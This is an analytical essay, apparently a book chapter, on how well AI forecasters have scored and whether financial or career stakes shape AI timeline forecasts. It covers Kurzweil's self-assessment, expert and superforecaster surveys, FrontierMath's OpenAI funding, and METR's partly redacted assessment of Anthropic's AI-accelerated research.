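Stuart Armstrong, who studied predictions about AI, wanted a score from people other than Kurzweil and his critics. He described the exercise in two posts on the discussion site LessWrong. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements. Armstrong asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them rated statements. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they could, from 1 for true to 5 for false, with 3 for "cannot decide". One volunteer rated all 172 and another only 10, and together the nine made 531 ratings.

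Some of Armstrong's rules were generous to Kurzweil. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011, two years late, and volunteers were not to mark it down for being obvious. The rules on vague wording were strict. Volunteers had to decide what a word such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and could not give an unclear statement the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's general test was whether somebody who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

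Armstrong reported that the volunteers rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results very little. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings.

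| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

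Kurzweil and the volunteers must have judged many of the same statements differently, because the different numbers of statements do not explain the gap between their results. Even if Armstrong's list contained all 147 of Kurzweil's predictions plus 25 false ones, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74 percent of the total. The volunteers also did not hold him to a tighter deadline.

The volunteers could have been wrong. Commenters suggested that they might not know which technologies were already on sale, and that strangers read vague statements less generously than their author does. Splitting the text into separate statements can also raise or lower the score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even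 though nobody had built the intelligent roads.

The percentages also lack a standard of comparison. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". But nobody knew the chance rate, and there was no similar list from another futurist of 1999 to compare with Kurzweil's. The scores show that Kurzweil overrated his record, but not that his rivals would have done better. Armstrong suspected that most people's forecasts for 2019 would have been much worse.

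Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate the further ahead he forecast, which is consistent with his overestimating the pace of technology. Some readers have argued that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, he judged well which products people would eventually want, but an inventor who launched them on his schedule would have been ten years early.

### Optimism or interest

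Commercial motives do not explain Kurzweil's predictions very well. The volunteers who rated his predictions for 2019 were unanimous on only five, all of which they marked false. These concerned telephone calls with three-dimensional images, and virtual reality so convincing that people could touch one another through it and often preferred it to meeting in person. Kurzweil had no known product of that kind, and he published the forecasts in 1999, before Singularity University and the supplements book existed. Enthusiasm for technology would lead to the same mistakes, although an author may also expect a book of bold predictions to sell better than a cautious one.

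Kurzweil's scoring deserves more suspicion than his forecasting. By 2010 he was giving paid talks and helping to run a school whose appeal depended on his record, and he scored that record himself. Other futurists are lenient with themselves too. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reviews a set of 1990s forecasts for 2025 that its author had helped to write, and rates 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct. The total, 88 percent, is slightly more than Kurzweil claimed. Forecasters remember what they meant, and can easily give themselves credit for that instead of what they wrote. People who sell forecasts for a living may do this more than others, but two professional futurists are not enough to tell.

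The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. *Futurist predictions*, a review of several forecasters' records, quotes Diamandis, Kurzweil's partner in Singularity University, as describing the 147 predictions as the ones Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's". This description presents one book's predictions for one year as a career record, and leaves out the forecasts for 2019. Kurzweil later told an audience that 86 percent "were correct to the year", according to AI for Good, a United Nations programme. By his own count in 2010, only 78 percent had come true by the end of 2009, and he expected the other 8 percent to come true late.

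## Do people with a stake forecast earlier dates? Evidence from surveys, 2007 to 2026

To tell whether a stake makes people forecast earlier dates, researchers need to compare many people who have a stake with many who don't. One person's record, even Kurzweil's, isn't enough. Researchers have made several such comparisons since 2007, for stakes ranging from the hope of escaping death to a job at an AI company.

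### The hope of living to see it

Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk in Linz, Austria, she collected all the public predictions she could find of when this technology would arrive, and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two matched in every case. Maes did not write up her talk or keep the data.

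The writer Kevin Kelly repeated the exercise in 2007 with predictions of the Singularity. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, he proposed a law that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had seen the same hope in forecasts of other technologies. Kelly's chart gave the law weak support. Only half of the forecasters placed the Singularity within their lifetimes, even though he assumed that they would all live to 100. This assumption matters a great deal for Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicted. His date fits Kelly's version of the law but misses Maes's by 27 years.

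Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the conjecture on a larger set of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these. Twelve of the 55 dates (22 percent) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after it, about 17 percent would have fallen in that range by chance, so there was little sign that the dates clustered around expected death.

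AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, ran a different test in *The Maes-Garreau Law*. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should expect to wait about 50 years and a 65-year-old about 15, so age and waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Neither test rules out the conjecture for the people Maes studied. AI Impacts points out that mind uploading or a Singularity might save a forecaster's life, while human-level AI alone would not. So people who hope for immortality may still pick convenient dates for the technologies that would provide it.

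AI Impacts also suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that people who expect AI early can be fearful instead. Half of its 421 forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most of them found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, so they are not typical. Wishful thinking is an unlikely reason for their early dates, but commitment to a cause could be one, since a danger gets more attention if it is close.

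### People who work on general AI

Armstrong and Sotala also considered a career motive. A researcher who says that AI is about twenty years away can claim to be doing important work, with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. In their data, 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, but so did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts, who had no such career to protect. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

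That comparison contained a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Five people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their test of Kelly's law did not use the column, so the error does not affect its result.

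AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted the same collection by occupation. It separated researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who try to build machines with the full range of human abilities, from other AI researchers. The table gives the median date in each group's predictions made since 2000, followed by two figures from Armstrong's corrected analysis.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
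|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers, whose careers depend most on the subject, expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers and 68 years sooner than outsiders. A professional stake would produce this pattern. However, the data are sparse, and the predictions were made over at least 12 years, so some forecasters knew more than others about recent progress. People with a striking date in mind may also be more likely to publish it. In a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts found much less difference between computer scientists and other academics.

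### How selection imitates bias

People who expect early success in a field are more likely to join it. AI Impacts notes that this alone can make a field look biased, even if all its members formed their opinions honestly.

Suppose 1,000 graduates each make a sincere guess about when general AI will arrive, and their guesses are spread evenly between 10 and 70 years. The 250 who expect it within 25 years decide to work on it, and the others choose different careers. The median guess is then 17.5 years inside the field and 47.5 years outside it, a 30-year gap that exists before anyone has earned a salary or owned a share.

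The choice of whom to survey can also introduce selection bias. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two were attendees of conferences that one or both of them had organised, including one on AGI. The other two were members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI authors. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31 percent) answered, and about two thirds of the respondents came from the conference groups.

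The median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040 among people from the AGI conference and 2050 among the most cited authors. The response rates were 65 and 29 percent, respectively. The survey's overall median, 2040, therefore gave a lot of weight to people interested enough in AGI to travel to a meeting about it. Müller and Bostrom reported the groups separately, but a reader who saw only the overall median would not know how much it depended on who was surveyed.

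### Industry, universities and independent forecasters

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues recruited more widely for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample.

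The wording of the questions affected the forecast dates more than most differences between groups did. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Researchers asked to name the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. A gap of ten or twenty years between two groups therefore means little unless both answered the same question.

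The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asks several groups the same questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The differences between the kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. The company staff did not stand out, although they should have if a stake led to early forecasts.

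In a second study by the institute and its partners, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked how likely AI was to surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The middle half of the economists' answers ranged from 7 to 20 percent. For the AI specialists, a group that combined company staff with policy researchers, the range was 5 to 20 percent.

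The two groups differed more over what such AI would do to the economy. Assuming progress that rapid, the median AI specialist expected American output to grow by 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5 percent for the median economist. Output would double in about 13 years at the higher rate and 20 at the lower. AI specialists might overrate the importance of their own product, but economists might rely too much on the precedent of earlier technologies, which spread slowly.

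The survey could have missed a difference in the dates because of who completed it. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. After eligibility checks, 27 AI company employees remained. They may not resemble their colleagues, and a sample that small would miss a moderate difference.

Company leaders, however, have forecast earlier dates than experts. Murphy and colleagues report that leaders of the top AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, reports a median expert forecast of 2050, at least 21 years later.

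Part of this gap comes from how AGI was defined. The panel required a system that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while the leaders chose their own definitions. The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, the date for a 50 percent chance would be in the late 2050s, which would widen the gap.

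The leaders have the largest financial stakes, but they also see unreleased models, and some founded their companies because they already thought AGI was near. All three would make their dates earlier. The company staff on the panel share some of the leaders' inside knowledge and often own shares, yet they forecast much like academics. This suggests a stake of ordinary size has little effect on survey answers, though it doesn't show how a very large stake affects what executives say in public.

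Independent forecasters gave earlier dates than the experts. The institute's "superforecasters" are people with an exceptional record of accuracy, mostly from a US government-sponsored forecasting tournament. Their median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

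Superforecasters may also have a stake, but in later dates. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, gains if customers believe that AI will not soon replace superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected to how the institute had summarised a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters. The objection may be right, but it deserves the same scrutiny as an AI company's claim that the date is close.

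### Who has been closer so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and related technologies. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred, and each group's median forecasts for two climate technologies.

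| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | Occurred |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Occurred |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Occurred |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Occurred |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
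| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, although both groups underestimated it. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made them less accurate there. A general tendency to expect fast progress would produce both results, because it improves forecasts only in fields that advance quickly. The experts' better AI forecasts therefore don't show that they knew something the superforecasters did not. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

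The superforecasters have since moved their AGI forecasts earlier. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, in 2022 they gave a 20.5 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2050. Their 2026 answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2047, under a different definition of AGI.

A later result also favours people who expected rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about twice the best figure when the survey began.

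80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that published AI researchers, the group that Grace and colleagues surveyed, have historically been too pessimistic about progress. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so early dates help its cause, but anyone can compare the researchers' past forecasts with what happened.

However, when Epoch AI scored 421 forecasters on events in 2025, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The forecasters as a group were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Lowering that forecast to allow for hype would have made it less accurate.

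These results concern events no more than four years ahead, so they cannot show whose date for AGI is right. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### A comparison with drug trials

Medical researchers have much better data on how a financial interest affects published findings. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, updated in 2017, compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results 27 percent more often and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, for example, about 64 percent of the manufacturer-funded studies would.

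The sponsored studies were at least as good as independent ones by the usual standards of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, but their conclusions matched their results less closely.

Selection and better information could explain part of this difference too, because companies pay to test products they have reason to think will work. Trials that compare rival drugs are more revealing, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined such trials of antipsychotic drugs and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 percent of the sponsored trials. A company can get a favourable result without falsifying data, for example by testing its rival's drug at an unsuitable dose.

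AI forecasters have similar freedom in choosing a benchmark, a start date or a definition of AGI. The medical evidence also suggests checking a forecaster's conclusions against their data.

The size of the sponsorship effect in drug studies can't be applied to AGI forecasts. Lundh and colleagues could compare thousands of studies whose results were already known, whereas AGI is a single event that has not yet happened. A 27 percent increase in favourable results also can't be converted into a number of years. A drug company pays for a particular study, while an AI researcher's salary and shares come from a career the researcher may have chosen because of a belief they already held.

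### How to separate interest, selection and information

To separate these causes, a study would have to start before people choose their careers. Researchers could ask several thousand doctoral students in computer science for their forecasts, then follow them for ten years as some join AI companies. If the students who later join AI companies already gave earlier dates than the others, selection accounts for that initial part of the gap.

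When people forecast earlier dates after joining a company, it is hard to tell why, because new employees gain shares and inside knowledge at the same time. Members of the same team see the same unreleased models, but their shares can differ greatly in value if the company's share price jumped between their starting dates. Researchers could record how far each person's forecast had moved since they were a student, then compare teammates with large and small holdings. A consistent difference would be evidence that financial interest affects forecasts.

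To test whether insiders have better information, researchers could show some of the insiders' evidence to randomly chosen outsiders and see whether the outsiders change their forecast dates. They should also score both groups' forecasts on questions that will be answered within two years.

| Observation | Selection | Interest | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before joining a company | Already earlier | No difference | No difference |
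| Forecasts after shares rise, with equal access to models | No change | Earlier | No change |
| Outsiders' forecasts after seeing insiders' evidence | No change | No change | Earlier |
| Insiders' accuracy on short-term questions | No better | No better | Better |

The study should also collect private forecasts from participants, pay them for accuracy, and compare those forecasts with their public ones. If executives said 2029 on stage and 2036 in the confidential survey, neither selection nor better information could explain the seven-year difference, because the same people would have given both dates. The difference would resemble the one between Jack Grubman's published ratings and his private email.

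Part of this is possible now, because the Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same panel repeatedly. 264 of the panel's experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the one in spring 2026. The institute could ask panel members who work in the industry what shares they hold, and track whether their forecast dates move with the value of those shares.

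## AI companies, investors and evaluators as publishers of trends, 2018 to 2026

Surveys can show whether people with a stake read the evidence differently from everyone else, but not whether a stake has affected the evidence itself, because both groups reason from the same few published trends. Companies that sell AI measured some of these trends themselves, paid for the measurement of others, or decided what outside measurers could see.

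### The first scaling charts

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI charted the computing used in the largest AI training runs since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

The chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program announced by Google's DeepMind in October 2017, which had used an exceptional amount of computing. At OpenAI's rate, the record would have risen about 500-fold by May 2020. OpenAI's own GPT-3, which came out that month, used at most about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues studied more than a hundred systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found a doubling time of about six months. Over five years, computing would grow about 1,000-fold at that rate and about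 200,000-fold at OpenAI's.

OpenAI was a non-profit when it published the chart. It set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so most of its financial interest in the trend came later. But the chart supported the case for raising money to buy computers, and it gave companies that believed it a reason to keep the trend going.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's loss changed with the amount of computing used to train it. Loss is lower the better the model predicts the next piece of text. If developers balanced the size of the model and the amount of training text well, loss was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. This regularity held over many orders of magnitude,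 so a company could estimate the loss from a large training run before paying for it. The company could not use it to predict which new abilities customers would get from an 11 percent lower loss.

Part of their advice was wrong. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much computing power make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. A commercial motive hardly explains the mistake, because OpenAI planned its own training runs with the 2020 results and stood to lose money if they were wrong. Several of the 2020 authors, including Kaplan and Amodei, left to found Anthropic, which raised money to scale up models further.

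Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the language of trends much more loosely in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He borrowed the name of a measured trend to describe a hope for the whole economy that was favourable to his company. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades, which would cut prices by 97 percent in the first ten years. Altman had no series of measurements showing such a decline, and American consumer prices have risen since he wrote. He predicted that AI would create enormous wealth and proposed taxing large companies and land to share it out, which he estimated could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

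### An essay and a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, which dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He estimated that the computing used for training and the efficiency with which algorithms used it were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together, these trends give a tenfold increase every year, or 10,000-fold in four years. His best guess for 2023 to 2027 was higher, at about 100,000-fold. He expected further gains from giving models tools and more time to work through problems.

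The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been of similar size, and he compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a clever secondary-school pupil. He therefore expected another such jump. Others could check his computing figures against public data, but the date depended on the comparison with children, which was his own judgement.

Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm the same year, also called Situational Awareness, and mentioned it in his biography on the essays' website, so readers could take his financial interest into account. He had written about the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, before he had a fund, which suggests that his beliefs led him to invest. But once he had the fund, he stood to gain if other investors came to agree with him.

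The fund grew to more than $20 billion, then lost most of its value in July 2026, when AI shares fell. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the fund had to sell most of its listed investments to the investment firm Citadel at a discount to repay its lenders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that the fund had returned with a $400 million bet by August. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that it then rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before another selloff in October.

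The latest reported size, from 19 November 2026, is more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments. Klotter (2026), however, reports in *13F-Filing* a 92 percent loss of value in 2026 and only nine remaining positions. Both figures can be right, because the American filings Klotter used cover listed securities but not private holdings. The largest known private holding is a stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $5 billion.

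The fund's losses are weak evidence of whether Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, because returns also depend on timing and borrowing. Suppose an investor puts in $100, borrows another $100 and buys AI shares that fall by 40 percent. The shares are now worth $120, of which the lender is owed $100, so the investor has lost 80 percent. If the lender demands repayment, the investor must sell, even if the shares later triple. A fund can also profit from a false forecast if it sells while other investors still believe the forecast.

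### The mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test made up of hundreds of original problems written by mathematicians. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the leading models solved less than 2 percent. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the test to acknowledge that OpenAI had funded the work.

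Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025 a post on LessWrong drew attention to the late acknowledgement and to OpenAI's access to the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that "we made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement". He said that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark but had agreed verbally not to train on it, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results independently.

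Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could also see the solutions to all but the 50 problems that Epoch was holding back.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3, and it scored about 10 percent. OpenAI had used a different version of the model in December, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. But anyone who extended a trend through the December score was relying on a result that customers could not reproduce with the released model.

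OpenAI could gain from the arrangement without influencing any scores. The test was hard enough to show its next model's progress, and OpenAI could study problems that its competitors could not. Epoch gained money and a benchmark it might not otherwise have been able to afford. The mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to help OpenAI.

Epoch AI now lists its clients and larger donors in *Funders*. The list includes further contracts with OpenAI in 2026, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a program to check answers to open problems. Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and investment firms have also paid Epoch for work. Aschenbrenner gave a $200,000 grant towards a new benchmark in January 2025. Epoch promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and seeks full editorial independence over what it publishes.

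The list gives amounts for donations but not for contracts, so readers can't calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from AI companies. Epoch says most of its income comes from grants and donations. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving alone has given it about $48 million since 2022.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. It reasons that these shares will gain value when its research matters most, which would help it fund more research. This is sensible planning, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a direct financial interest in that progress being fast.

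### Anthropic measures its own work

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its own work its model Claude does. Infobae reported two of them in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a securities filing from that October. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, and the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

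The 26 percent figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's models, which could have overstated Claude's role. If Claude really led 10 percent of the work and the models wrongly credited it with leading 18 percent of the rest, the result would also be 26 percent. But with that error rate, the models would have reported at least 18 percent in February too. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, a constant tendency to overcredit Claude can't explain the rise. The 26 percent figure itself remains doubtful, because it depends on what counts as leading a piece of research.

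The share of code written by AI is easier to count, but it depends on which code the company includes. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while a headline in The Decoder put the share above 90 percent. Both articles reported on Anthropic's argument for being able to slow AI development.

The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Suppose an engineer spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking the results. If Claude made the coding instantaneous, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects, because the other work would take as long as before. Forty-five times as much code would then mean far more code per project. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, made a similar argument about Anthropic's earlier figures, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. Output could more than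 double if faster coding allows researchers to replace some of their thinking with extra experiments.

Anthropic had accepted part of this objection. According to TokenFeed, it said that an earlier eightfold rise in output almost certainly overstated the real gain, and an internal survey of 130 employees put the gain at fourfold. But people can badly misjudge their own speed in such surveys. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on software they knew well. They thought AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then.

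A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its product is doing more and more of its research. A high figure also supports Anthropic's public argument that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. In its safety reports, however, Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low figure, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automation of research is a plausible cause.

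In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

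The published statement was therefore more cautious about acceleration than the private one. This is the opposite of hype, and it is consistent with both the company's interest in staying below its own threshold and ordinary editing of an uncertain estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation, thinks the company has already met it.

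### An outside check with most of the evidence removed

Anthropic allowed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff to spend eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

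METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that version had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

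Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

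Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible commercial reason for the redactions even if the evidence fully supports METR's conclusion. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

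The conclusion spread quickly. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. By that calculation, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario several of them had written about how AI could start to automate its own development. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

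A similar process turned UUNET's claim about its own network into a government statistic about the whole internet. Unlike UUNET, METR published the uncertainty and disclosed that it had relied on redacted evidence, so careful readers could find the limits of the claim. But much of the change in the forecasts by Lifland and his colleagues came from METR's estimate, so the forecasts and METR's report aren't two separate pieces of evidence.

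### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known trend, in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, does not depend on a company's confidential data. Its staff give models software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that skilled people have also done. They fit a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50 percent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

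In a year, 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time (27 × 2^(12/3.6)), or to about 90 hours with the seven-month doubling time (27 × 2^(12/7)).

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours | 22 months |
| 7 months | about 90 hours | about 290 hours | 43 months |

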